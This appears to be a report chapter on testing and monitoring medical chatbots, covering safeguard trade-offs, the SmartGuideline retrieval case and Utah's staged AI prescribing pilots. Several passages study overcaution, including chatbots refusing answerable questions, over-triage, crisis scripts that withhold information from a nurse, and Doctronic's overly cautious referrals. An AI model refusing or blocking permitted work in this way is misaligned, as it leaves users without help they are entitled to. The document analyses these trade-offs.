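The objection is strongest for rare harms. At the Penda trial's rate of enrolment, recruiting 100,000 patients would take about two and a half years. The largest chatbots have enough users to reach that number within days, but their developers would also have to find out what happened to those users afterwards. Even Penda, which telephones its patients as part of routine care, got an answer from only 39% of those in the 2025 study.

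## Safeguards and their side effects

Developers have to reduce the failures that testing exposes, but most safeguards against one kind of failure make another kind more likely. For example, a rule that stops a chatbot from guessing also blocks some correct answers. The table lists the main safeguards and the new errors to look for with each.

| Safeguard | Failure it targets | New error it can cause | Evidence that it works |
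|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Use beyond the intended purpose | No help with an emergency outside the scope | Results on out-of-scope messages, including emergencies |
| Answers from approved sources | Hallucination | Omission; misplaced trust in citations | Accuracy and completeness of the same model with and without the sources |
| Refusal | Hallucination | Omission | Share of answerable questions refused, and what users do next |
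| Asking for missing facts | Failing to ask | Delay; users who give up | Critical facts obtained, and messages before urgent advice |
| Emergency and crisis escalation | Under-triage; mishandled crisis | Over-triage | Both error rates, at each level of urgency |
| Human review | Any error a reviewer can see | Over-trust; delay; extra work | Share of known errors that reviewers correct |
| Disclaimers | Users who trust a wrong answer | Neglect of stronger safeguards | What users do after a wrong answer, with and without the disclaimer |

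### Narrow scope

A developer can narrow a chatbot's scope by instructing the model to stay on its subject, or by adding a separate program that blocks off-topic messages. In February 2025, Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held a workshop on hallucinations. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, some participants wanted to sort uses into no-go areas (where AI should never act without human oversight), caution zones (such as summarising notes) and safe zones. They put "patient engagement" in the safe zones, which is doubtful for a chatbot because a patient who asks to move an appointment may add that chest pain is the reason.

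The participants also worried about "function creep". A narrow product usually runs on a general model, which can still answer questions nobody validated it for. Such answers are hard to notice because many of them are correct.

But strictly limiting a chatbot's scope can also be dangerous. If someone tells an acne chatbot that her tongue is swelling after taking a new antibiotic, and it replies only that it can discuss acne, she could die. A narrow chatbot still needs to recognise emergencies of every kind, and its developer should test it on them.

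### Answers from approved sources: the SmartGuideline case

In retrieval, software splits a set of approved documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software searches for the most relevant passages and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. The user can then check the answer against the cited passage.

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline does this for British clinicians. It uses guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and part of the British National Formulary, a standard drug reference. It stores them as a graph that links related items and withholds an answer if it can't find the information. AutoMedica tested it in the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the MHRA explore regulatory problems using real products. Human reviewers checked every answer.

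| | Early SmartGuideline | GPT-4o | Later SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 333 | 80 | 436 | 436 |
| Hallucinations | 0 | 6 (7.5%), all major | 0 | 23 (5.3%) |
| Omissions | 35 (10.5%) | 0 | 5 (1.1%) | 3 (0.7%) |

A major hallucination is one that could mislead a clinical decision. An omission here means the system gave no answer, usually because it wrongly reported that it lacked the information.

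In the early test, the safeguard exchanged 7.5 major hallucinations per 100 questions for 10.5 omissions. Let $r$ be the harm of an average omission as a fraction of the harm of an average major hallucination. The safeguard reduces total harm only if

$$10.5 \times r < 7.5, \quad \text{so} \quad r < 0.71.$$

SmartGuideline, which produced no hallucinations, does better than GPT-4o if an omission is half as harmful as a major hallucination, but worse if the two are equally harmful.

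For a clinician, $r$ is probably well below 0.7, because a refusal is visible and the guideline is a few clicks away. It could be much higher for a patient at home who has nobody else to ask. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* gives omissions the lowest severity score, on the grounds that an empty answer contains nothing to base a decision on. That score is too low, since the clinician still has to decide and may do so without the guideline. Some workshop participants thought that missing information could be as harmful as a hallucination, or more harmful if the clinician doesn't know it is missing.

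The break-even point of 0.71 is also imprecise. GPT-4o was tested only 80 times, although the study's own sample-size calculation required at least 203 answers from each system. GPT-4o's true rate of major hallucinations could be from about 3% to 16%, which puts the break-even point between 0.3 and 1.5. SmartGuideline's larger sample gives a tighter limit, but by the $3/n$ rule its true rate could still be as high as 0.9%. The size of that sample is also uncertain. The programme report gives 413 tests, which lowers SmartGuideline's omission rate to 8.5%, but 413 is the sum of 333 and 80, so it may be the total for both systems.

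The comparison also favoured SmartGuideline, because the questions came from the sources it searches (NICE guidance and the formulary) and because GPT-4o was nine months old in February 2025. Several generations of models have replaced GPT-4o since. If a current model made major hallucinations on 1.5% of these questions (an invented figure), the early SmartGuideline would reduce harm only if an omission were less than 0.14 times as harmful as a major hallucination.

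AutoMedica then reduced the omissions by adding drug data from the formulary, because the early version searched only NICE guidelines and many of the questions concerned drugs. In the later test, SmartGuideline had only two more omissions than GPT-4o and 23 fewer hallucinations, so it would reduce harm unless an omission were more than 11 times as harmful as a hallucination. That figure overstates the advantage, because 12 of the 23 hallucinations involved correct information that the source did not support. Counting only the seven that MHRA classed as factual errors, the break-even point is 3.5, which still leaves a comfortable margin. Developers therefore should not assume that avoiding hallucinations requires a high omission rate.

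Some of the remaining omissions depended on wording. SmartGuideline answered a question about signs that indicate the need to refer a patient with a venous leg ulcer, but not one about the "referral criteria". AutoMedica had also run 1,000 questions ten times each and found that the answers to each question kept nearly the same meaning. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't help a doctor who phrases a question in a way the system fails to answer.

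### When retrieval makes answers worse

SmartGuideline had a small, well-organised library that matched its questions, but retrieval from a broader library can do harm. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts check each stage of a typical system on 200 questions. For 31% of the questions, none of the top 16 passages was relevant. Retrieval lowered GPT-4o's share of factual responses from 68% to 62%. When the search missed the necessary evidence, the models also left out facts they had given without retrieval.

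Citations can have the side effect of making a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians dermatology questions before and after they saw a retrieval tool's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right at first and the tool was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the tool's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if one did.

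These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with supportive-looking sources may have been more plausible to begin with. Still, a developer that advertises citations as a safety feature should check whether each cited passage supports the claim, and whether users notice when it doesn't.

### Refusal when information is lacking

The hard part of refusal is deciding when there is too little evidence to answer. Chanda and colleagues' tool classified the evidence it found as sufficient for only 45.5% of 4,855 questions. If it refused the rest, it would leave unanswered many questions that a good model could probably answer from its training.

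Accuracy on the questions a chatbot answers is a misleading measure, because a developer can raise it by making the chatbot refuse difficult questions. The developer should report the refusal rate alongside accuracy, and separately count refusals of questions that the approved sources answer.

The wording of a refusal also affects how much harm it does. Suppose a woman asks whether she can take a new migraine drug while breastfeeding, and the chatbot's sources don't cover it. If the chatbot replies only "I can't help with that," she may guess. It would be better for the chatbot to explain that its sources have no information on breastfeeding, tell her to ask a pharmacist before the first dose, and answer any part of the question that it can. Only a test with users can show whether they would ask the pharmacist.

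### Prompts to ask for missing facts

Chatbots often answer before they have enough information. *CARE-Bench* tested 11 models on cases that reveal the patient's information in stages. When the right next step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of answers did so, even with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. The instruction improved the overall scores of ten models, but it did not tell them to ask questions, so an instruction to do so might work better.

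In one example, a user told ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" It gave advice about sitting down, then a long list of symptoms that call for an ambulance, then a list of harmless causes. It asked whether the user had any of the dangerous symptoms only at the end. Nearly everything in the answer was useful, but a dizzy person could easily stop reading before the questions.

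A developer can enforce the questions in software, for instance by preventing the chatbot from offering harmless explanations until the user has answered them. Breda and colleagues' study of Fitbit users suggests that this kind of interview improves diagnosis. But the questions can delay urgent advice. A man who writes that he has crushing chest pain and is sweating has already given enough information, and four more questions would waste time. Developers should test each emergency twice, once with the warning signs in the first message and once without them. The chatbot should give urgent advice at once in the first case and ask questions in the second. Developers should also count how many users leave before the questions end.

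### Emergency and crisis escalation

Escalation means sending the user to urgent human help. The chatbot never knows for certain that a case is an emergency, so it needs a threshold. Let $p$ be the probability of an emergency, and suppose that missing one is $R$ times as harmful as an unnecessary trip to hospital. Sending the user to hospital does less expected harm if

$$p \times R > 1 - p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+R}.$$

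The chatbot should send people whose chance of an emergency is above 50% if $R = 1$, or above about 9% if $R = 10$.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to re-examine the ChatGPT Health triage study. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10% of other cases. Newer or larger models caught 94% to 100%, with false alarms in 12% to 28%. The researchers also asked GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, for the probability of an emergency in each case. Its estimates ranked the cases well, which suggests that much of the problem lay in the model's threshold for calling a case an emergency rather than in its medical knowledge. When they told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies, with no increase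 in false alarms.

This is encouraging because a developer can add such an instruction in minutes. But the 64 emergencies in this analysis covered only two conditions, and the researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself. The effect also varied between models. The Claude models moved in the right direction but by less than instructed, so a developer has to measure the effect on its own product.

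The simplest way to eliminate under-triage is to tell every user to go to hospital. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users with symptoms have an emergency (all the numbers in this table are invented).

| Policy | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary visits | Extra visits per extra emergency caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 2 | 98 | – |
| Lower threshold | 1 | 147 | 49 |
| Send everyone | 0 | 980 | 833 |

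The lower threshold reduces harm if a missed emergency is more than 49 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, which is easy to believe for a heart attack. Catching the last emergency requires 833 more visits. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that a single catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. That is right, but only up to some number of false alarms. *CARE-Bench* cites research that links crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes, so some of the harm from false alarms falls on other patients who are ill. Users who repeatedly get the same advice may also start to ignore it.

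Tests of escalation must measure how soon the chatbot tells people to seek care. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, found that in 77 of 100 emergencies the small model Llama 3.1 8B advised same-day care when the patient needed care immediately, a delay that can kill someone with meningitis. A test that checked only whether the model recommended care would have rated it perfectly safe, because it never sent an emergency patient home.

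A chatbot's overall error rate can also be lower than its error rate for the sickest patients. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases but 8% of high-risk ones. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 22%.

Escalation for a suicidal user takes more than showing a telephone number. *Large language models for late-life depression* scored whether answers contained all the elements of a good crisis response. ChatGPT's did in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini's in 8 and Doubao's in 4. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's crisis banner could vanish when a message included normal laboratory results, so the trigger needs its own tests. These should include harmless messages, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, because a chatbot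 that answers them with a crisis script withholds information the nurse needs.

### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Reviewers catch many errors when they know the facts. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review of speech-recognition notes cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewer of such a note is often the person who dictated it. A doctor who checks a chatbot's advice to a stranger has much less to compare it with.

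Omissions are harder to catch. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the fabrication, and the least experienced left it in. The researchers concluded that the omitted items were probably unimportant, because 58% of the notes the same doctors had written by hand lacked the same item. But the doctors and the AI may both have missed something important, in which case review would not help.

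*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure such shared blind spots before they adopt a tool. Clinicians and the model answer the same cases separately, and the hospital counts how often both are wrong. In the paper's invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases ($0.095 \times 0.075$), but the hospital finds 1.5%. A safety case that multiplied the two error rates would understate the remaining risk by about half.

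The audit needs a lot of data. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass the suggested test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases. The audit also measures clinicians who have not seen the model's answer, and seeing it changes their judgement. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which wrong AI advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even after 20 hours of training in AI. They recommend that clinicians record their own judgement first, which protects against over-trust but gives up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

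Some of the evidence is encouraging. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors revised their plans after seeing AI suggestions. They often adopted only some of the suggestions, and very few of their changes made a plan worse. But these doctors were taking part in a study, and a doctor with 60 messages to approve in a morning may be less careful.

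Review also takes time. A Dartmouth team studied AI-drafted replies using 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. According to Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, the drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and created more editing work than they saved. Developers can use a second AI model to find the drafts that need attention, but it will miss some. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians found errors in 57 of 100 drafts, while one automated checker flagged 43 and another flagged 36.

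### Whether disclaimers change behaviour

Disclaimers have almost disappeared from chatbots' answers to medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of language models' answers in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. It recommends making them compulsory, which would be worthwhile only if they work.

There is little evidence that disclaimers help. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts about medicine, finance and AI, with no disclaimer or with one in small type, in bold or in a banner. These differences had no significant effect on how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. A few took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The study is too small to rule out a useful effect, and its main measure is poor, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated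 its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 from those who saw it in bold.

A rating of trust would be weak evidence that a disclaimer works. A developer that relies on a disclaimer should give users some wrong answers about invented cases, show the disclaimer to a random half, and count how many in each group check the answer or seek care. Even an effective disclaimer can't do much about omissions, because a user who reads "check important information" doesn't know which information is missing. A specific warning, such as "call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm", gives the user something to act on. ISO 14971 ranks warnings below safer design and protective measures, and nothing in this evidence supports ranking them higher.

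### Proof that a repair worked

Developers often announce that they have fixed a failure. Proof of the fix should have three parts, which AutoMedica's leg ulcer question can illustrate.

The developer first reruns each failed case several times. One good answer to the question about referral criteria would be informative if SmartGuideline had refused it every time before, but even ten in a row could be luck if it had refused only occasionally.

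The second part is a set of unseen cases of the same kind, because the developer may have fixed only that phrase. For SmartGuideline, these would include referral questions about other diseases, in the various phrasings that doctors use. Kim and colleagues did this well. They used the original 200 questions to find out why retrieval failed, then improved the search and added a filter to remove irrelevant passages. They tested the result on thousands of other questions and cases, including 2,019 real dermatology consultations. The repaired system beat ordinary retrieval with all nine models they tried, but for the two strongest models it was no better than no retrieval. A developer that changes its foundation model should therefore check whether it still needs the repair.

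The third part is to check that nothing else got worse. The developer reruns the tests for every serious hazard, especially the opposite error, such as omissions after a repair for hallucinations or unnecessary referrals after a repair for missed emergencies. It should decide in advance how much deterioration it would accept and test enough cases to detect that much. Chanda and colleagues set a limit of one percentage point of accuracy and showed that adding retrieval did not lower accuracy by more than that. But they compared accuracy only on questions for which the tool had found enough evidence. A developer that did the same after adding a refusal rule would leave out the questions on which the rule could do harm.

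## Supervised release, monitoring and correction

No affordable trial can rule out rare harms, so a developer has to keep looking for them after release. The developer can limit the damage by giving the chatbot independence in steps. At first, a clinician approves every output before it reaches the patient. If the results are good enough, the clinician reads the outputs after the patient has received them, and later reads only a sample. Doctors train in much the same way, and *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical board, lists a "digital residency" for AI among the long-term options. Staged authorisation in Britain is based on the same idea.

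### The Utah pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company while it collects data. Its pilot with the company Doctronic began in January 2026 and covers prescription renewals for about 190 common drugs. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The software compares the prescription with pharmacy records, then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

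A second company, Legion, has an agreement to renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Nolla Health's AI goes further by writing first prescriptions. It uses photographs of the patient's face and structured answers to choose from a list of preapproved topical acne treatments. The service does not treat severe acne.

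| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% a month | Monthly | Weekly |

Nolla's second stage ends at the 500th patient in Bruce's account, but ASCO AI in Oncology reports 500 patients in that stage alone, which would end it at the 600th. Doctronic's terms come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title. It is unclear how Doctronic will apply them, because the agreement requires it to check every case in the second stage, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI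 prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it will check 10%.

Legion's AI can gain independence only if physicians agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows four disagreements and then nine. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company will measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate, so an outsider can't tell which results would keep Doctronic in the first stage. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state has since asked companies to publish a quarterly report with the date of each move to a new stage and the results that justified it.

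### The first results

For every 100 requests in Doctronic's first five months of results, the AI recommended renewal in 72 and passed the other 28 to a physician. The physician who reviewed the 72 recommendations agreed with about 65 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other six or seven. A second physician reviewed these disputed cases and usually sided with the AI, leaving about two that neither physician accepted. Of the 28 requests the AI passed on, the physician considered about nine referrals overly cautious.

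The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians accepted 97%. The 97% is biased upward because the second physician read only the cases the first disputed, which could raise the figure but not lower it. A second physician would probably have questioned some of the renewals the first accepted.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, judged only a small sample of renewals, and relied on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a recent diagnosis of kidney disease, the reviewer might not have known about it either. The state has started an independent evaluation, which should also question some patients again or check their full medical records.

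Doctronic's 91% would clearly fail Legion's standard, but a human doctor might fail it too. According to the slides for the medical board, physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. Utah now expects companies to measure how often human reviewers disagree with each other and to publish that figure next to the AI's. This comparison is sensible but treats all disagreements alike, so a developer should also count the dangerous ones separately and set a much stricter limit for them.

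Doctronic graded its disagreements by risk. After about three months, it had reported none worse than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office considered these unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

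Nolla reports that before the Utah pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. The company's agreement rate doesn't measure how serious the disagreements were.

### Doctors' objections

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, without which patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

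The next day, state officials refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that physicians were still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The first point is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it does not address the board's objection to the later stages, when nobody will approve renewals beforehand. The agreement also sets no pass marks, so it is unclear what missing a benchmark would mean.

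Two weeks later, the state proposed changes that brought it much closer to the doctors' position. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommends removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent operations and new painkillers before each refill, and send the case to a physician if any answer was "yes". Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a recent blood test. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a term of service under which it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

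Members of the medical and pharmacy boards exposed these hazards by reading the list of drugs and raising concerns in public. The monthly safety data had not revealed them, and could hardly have done so in a few months with few patients. A developer can get the same scrutiny before launch by giving its plan to clinicians with no stake in it, including sceptical ones.

The memorandum is less convincing on medical records. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not whether her kidneys are failing or she is pregnant. The office encouraged access to full records rather than requiring it, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. It also argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. Yet in the same document it proposes blood tests for several drugs still on the list. Requiring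 full records for those drugs alone would have fitted the office's evidence better.

### What 500 clean cases establish

If physicians find no serious error in Nolla's first 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the $3/n$ rule, or 600 serious errors in every 100,000 prescriptions. With no serious error in the first 100 patients, after which the AI begins to prescribe without prior approval, the upper bound is 3%.

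That may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, although a few products are unsafe in pregnancy. It would be far too high for a drug that prevents strokes. The number of supervised cases should therefore depend on how much harm an error could do, but Utah set the same numbers, 250 and 1,000, for everything on a list that runs from vitamins to blood thinners.

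Doctronic also has few cases for each drug, because its patients are spread over so many drugs. Even the full 1,250 patients average fewer than seven per drug. A developer could require separate evidence for each drug or group of drugs before ending supervision, so that good results with antihistamines don't count towards anticoagulants.

More supervision need not be very expensive. To bring the upper bound on the serious error rate down to one in 10,000, physicians would have to review 30,000 cases without finding a serious error. If each review took two minutes (an invented figure), the work would take 1,000 hours, which a company with a large audience can easily afford.

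The rule also works only if a reviewer can recognise an error by reading the case. A physician who checks yesterday's prescriptions can spot a wrong dose but not a bleed that begins three weeks later. The FDA has asked how far evidence gathered after release could replace evidence gathered before it, and the answer depends on whether anyone would notice delayed harms like this.

### Monitoring after release

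Random samples of conversations give the fairest estimate of how often a chatbot fails, because every conversation has the same chance of selection. But they are a slow way to discover rare failures. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious failure and that clinicians read 50 conversations a week. The chance that they see at least one failure in a given week is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05.$$

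Clinicians reviewing the conversations will take 20 weeks, on average, to find the first dangerous answer. If the chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a week, about 2,000 people will have received a dangerous answer by then. The wait will be longer if clinicians sometimes overlook a dangerous answer when they read it.

Automated flags can improve these odds. A program, often another language model, reads every conversation and marks those that look risky, such as one where the user mentioned chest pain and the answer did not mention an ambulance. If the program flags 2% of conversations and these include 80% of the failures, about one flagged conversation in 25 contains a failure.

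| Conversations that clinicians read each week | Chance of seeing a failure that week |
|---|---|
| 50 at random | 5% |
| 500 at random | 39% |
| 3,000 at random | 95% |
| 40 flagged and 10 at random | 81% |

Reviewers who use flags find far more failures in 50 interactions than they would in 500 without flags. The ten interactions chosen at random are still worth keeping, because a flag finds only the kinds of failure that its designers thought of. Doctronic's agreement provides for both methods, with a language model checking every interaction and physicians reading a sample.

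User reports can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, and they cost little to collect. A button for reporting harmful answers should send the report to a clinician rather than to general customer support. But users can report only what they notice. A man wrongly told that his chest pain is indigestion may feel reassured and give the answer a thumbs-up. The absence of reports to the Utah office is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially because the agreement requires Doctronic to report only harm of which it "becomes aware".

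To learn about other harm, the developer has to ask, for example by messaging users a few days after a conversation about a worrying symptom or phoning a random sample of patients after a prescription renewal. Penda Health's experience in Kenya suggests that most patients may not answer, and those in hospital are probably among the hardest to reach. With patients' consent, a prescribing service can also check later pharmacy records and hospital admissions. It needs a comparison group to interpret these records, because some patients on heart drugs will go to hospital however good the AI is.

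Developers should also rerun their benchmarks at fixed intervals, even when they have changed nothing themselves. This is the quickest way to detect a change in the model because the cases stay the same, so any difference in the results must come from the system or from chance. However, these benchmarks will miss problems caused by a change in users. If a chatbot for adults becomes popular with teenagers, its score on the old cases will stay the same while its answers to real users get worse.

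### Why harm at home is rarely traced to a chatbot

A hospital usually keeps the advice and the outcome in the same record, but when someone uses a chatbot at home, the two are recorded in different places. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about pain in her jaw, reads that it is probably her teeth, and dies of a heart attack that night. The developer's records contain the advice and show only that she never wrote again, which is also true of many healthy users. The hospital's records contain the heart attack but not the conversation, and her doctors have no reason to look for another cause, since people who never use chatbots also die of heart attacks.

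Even someone who finds the conversation can't be sure that it mattered, because the user might have gone to bed anyway. Researchers could estimate how many people in a large group of users delayed care because of the advice, but they would need the users' conversations and medical outcomes, and a similar group without the chatbot to compare them with.

The cases that become known tend to have unusual features. The man who replaced salt with sodium bromide had a rare poisoning, which led his doctors to look for an unusual source. Families have found conversations about suicide on a relative's phone after a death. An ordinary heart attack or a late cancer diagnosis doesn't prompt this kind of search, so the published cases are a poor guide to which harms are most common.

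Doctors could help by asking patients whether they consulted a chatbot before they came, as they already ask about other medicines. If a service connects to hospital records, as Health in ChatGPT does, its developer could also check, with users' permission, whether those it had advised to stay at home were admitted within the next week. Many users would reasonably hesitate to agree, but the developer would learn much more from a sample of volunteers than from conversations alone. Doctronic could hardly follow up users of its general health chat, because the chat is anonymous by default, but it could follow up people who renew prescriptions, because they have all proved who they are.

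### Drift and updates

A chatbot's performance can change after release, which engineers call drift. Its users may change, as in the example of the teenagers. Medical knowledge also changes, so an answer that was correct at launch becomes wrong when a regulator withdraws a drug or a guideline lowers a threshold. The developer or its supplier may also change the system, which is the most abrupt cause of drift.

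A new foundation model can be better on average but worse at something important. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower on HealthBench Professional than the version it replaced. Smaller changes can matter too. For example, a chatbot told to keep its answers short may stop asking about breathlessness. Changes to the medical library, filters, reasoning effort or threshold for sending people to hospital can have similar effects.

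An AI system may change after its 250th patient, which complicates staged release because the evidence from each stage comes from the version in use at the time. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many of its referrals too cautious. The Utah office, however, considers overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If Doctronic loosens the threshold, it will have no record of unsupervised success with the renewals that the system newly approves. The agreement allows for continuous improvement of the system and does not require the count of supervised patients to restart after a change.

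Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned of what she calls "scope creep". Once a tool is accepted, its vendor may be able to make large changes with much less scrutiny than the original received.

To control changes, a developer first needs to record which foundation model, instructions, medical library, filters and settings produced each conversation. When someone reports a dangerous answer, the developer can reproduce it and find other users who talked to the same version. A company that rents its foundation model also needs a contract that guarantees enough notice to test a replacement before it loses access to the old version.

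The amount of retesting should match what the change could affect. A corrected spelling in one article may need only a few checks, but a new foundation model needs the full set of tests for every serious hazard. The developer can then try the new version in shadow deployment before releasing it to 1% of users with closer monitoring. If a prescribing system gets a new foundation model, physicians should also go back to approving each prescription for at least a few hundred cases.

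### Predetermined change control plans

Medical device law normally requires the manufacturer to seek new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That is impractical for software that improves every few months. In 2022, the US Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

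Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for changing a device should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each one, and assess the benefits and risks. For example, a hypothetical plan for an acne prescriber might let the company update the model that reads photographs. Before using the new version, the company would have to show on 1,000 unseen photographs that it agrees with dermatologists at least as often as the old one, for light and dark skin separately, and never selects a product that is unsafe for a pregnant patient. If the new version failed, the company would keep the old one. Adding tablets for severe acne would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

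Such a plan requires the developer to choose its pass marks before it sees the results. It works best for narrow changes. Replacing the foundation model of an open-ended chatbot could alter its answers to any question, and nobody can assess the risks of a model that does not exist yet. The developer can still commit to the tests that any replacement must pass.

General-purpose chatbots have no device authorisation that an update plan could accompany, but their developers could still publish such a plan. Anyone could then check whether the next update followed it.

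### Incident reports to regulators

Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which the MHRA runs, accepts reports from anyone about suspected side effects of medicines and problems with medical devices, including software. Device manufacturers must by law report serious incidents, and since June 2025 the deadline has generally been 15 days. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA within 30 days about deaths and serious injuries that their device may have contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they recurred. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily, and the FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

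The rule about malfunctions would be very useful for chatbots. A transcript in which a chatbot tells a man with crushing chest pain to take an antacid would be reportable even if he ignored the advice and survived. But the rule applies only to medical devices, and most chatbots people consult about their health are not authorised as devices. It is also unclear whether the rule covers the prescribing pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the questions of whether its AI is a device and whether it needed FDA review, since a state can waive only its own rules.

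Few people would think to file a device report about ChatGPT, and no one can report a chatbot until someone suspects it. Finding no reports in either database is therefore almost no evidence that a chatbot is safe.

The reports that do arrive are hard to use. Nobody knows how many people used the product, so a count of reports doesn't give a rate, and many reports lack the details needed to establish a cause. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen, Stern and colleagues, 2025) examined reports in the FDA's MAUDE database for about 950 AI devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety. A useful report about a chatbot would need the full conversation, the chatbot's version and what happened to the patient. The developer holds the first two, so it should give users an easy way to download them.

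Utah's pilots have a more direct channel for reporting problems. Before a renewal begins, Doctronic must tell the patient that an AI is handling the request and how to complain to the state office. It must also include complaints and known harm in its reports to the office. In October 2026, the state announced partnerships with outside evaluators for its clinical pilots, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*. The state will need them because officials were asking the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals.

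### From report to repair

Suppose a woman tells a developer that its chatbot blamed her father's chest pain on indigestion and that he is now in hospital with a heart attack. The developer should save the conversation and its version record the same day, and have a clinician judge how serious the failure is. Engineers should then rerun the case many times with different wordings, and search for other recent conversations in which users described similar pain.

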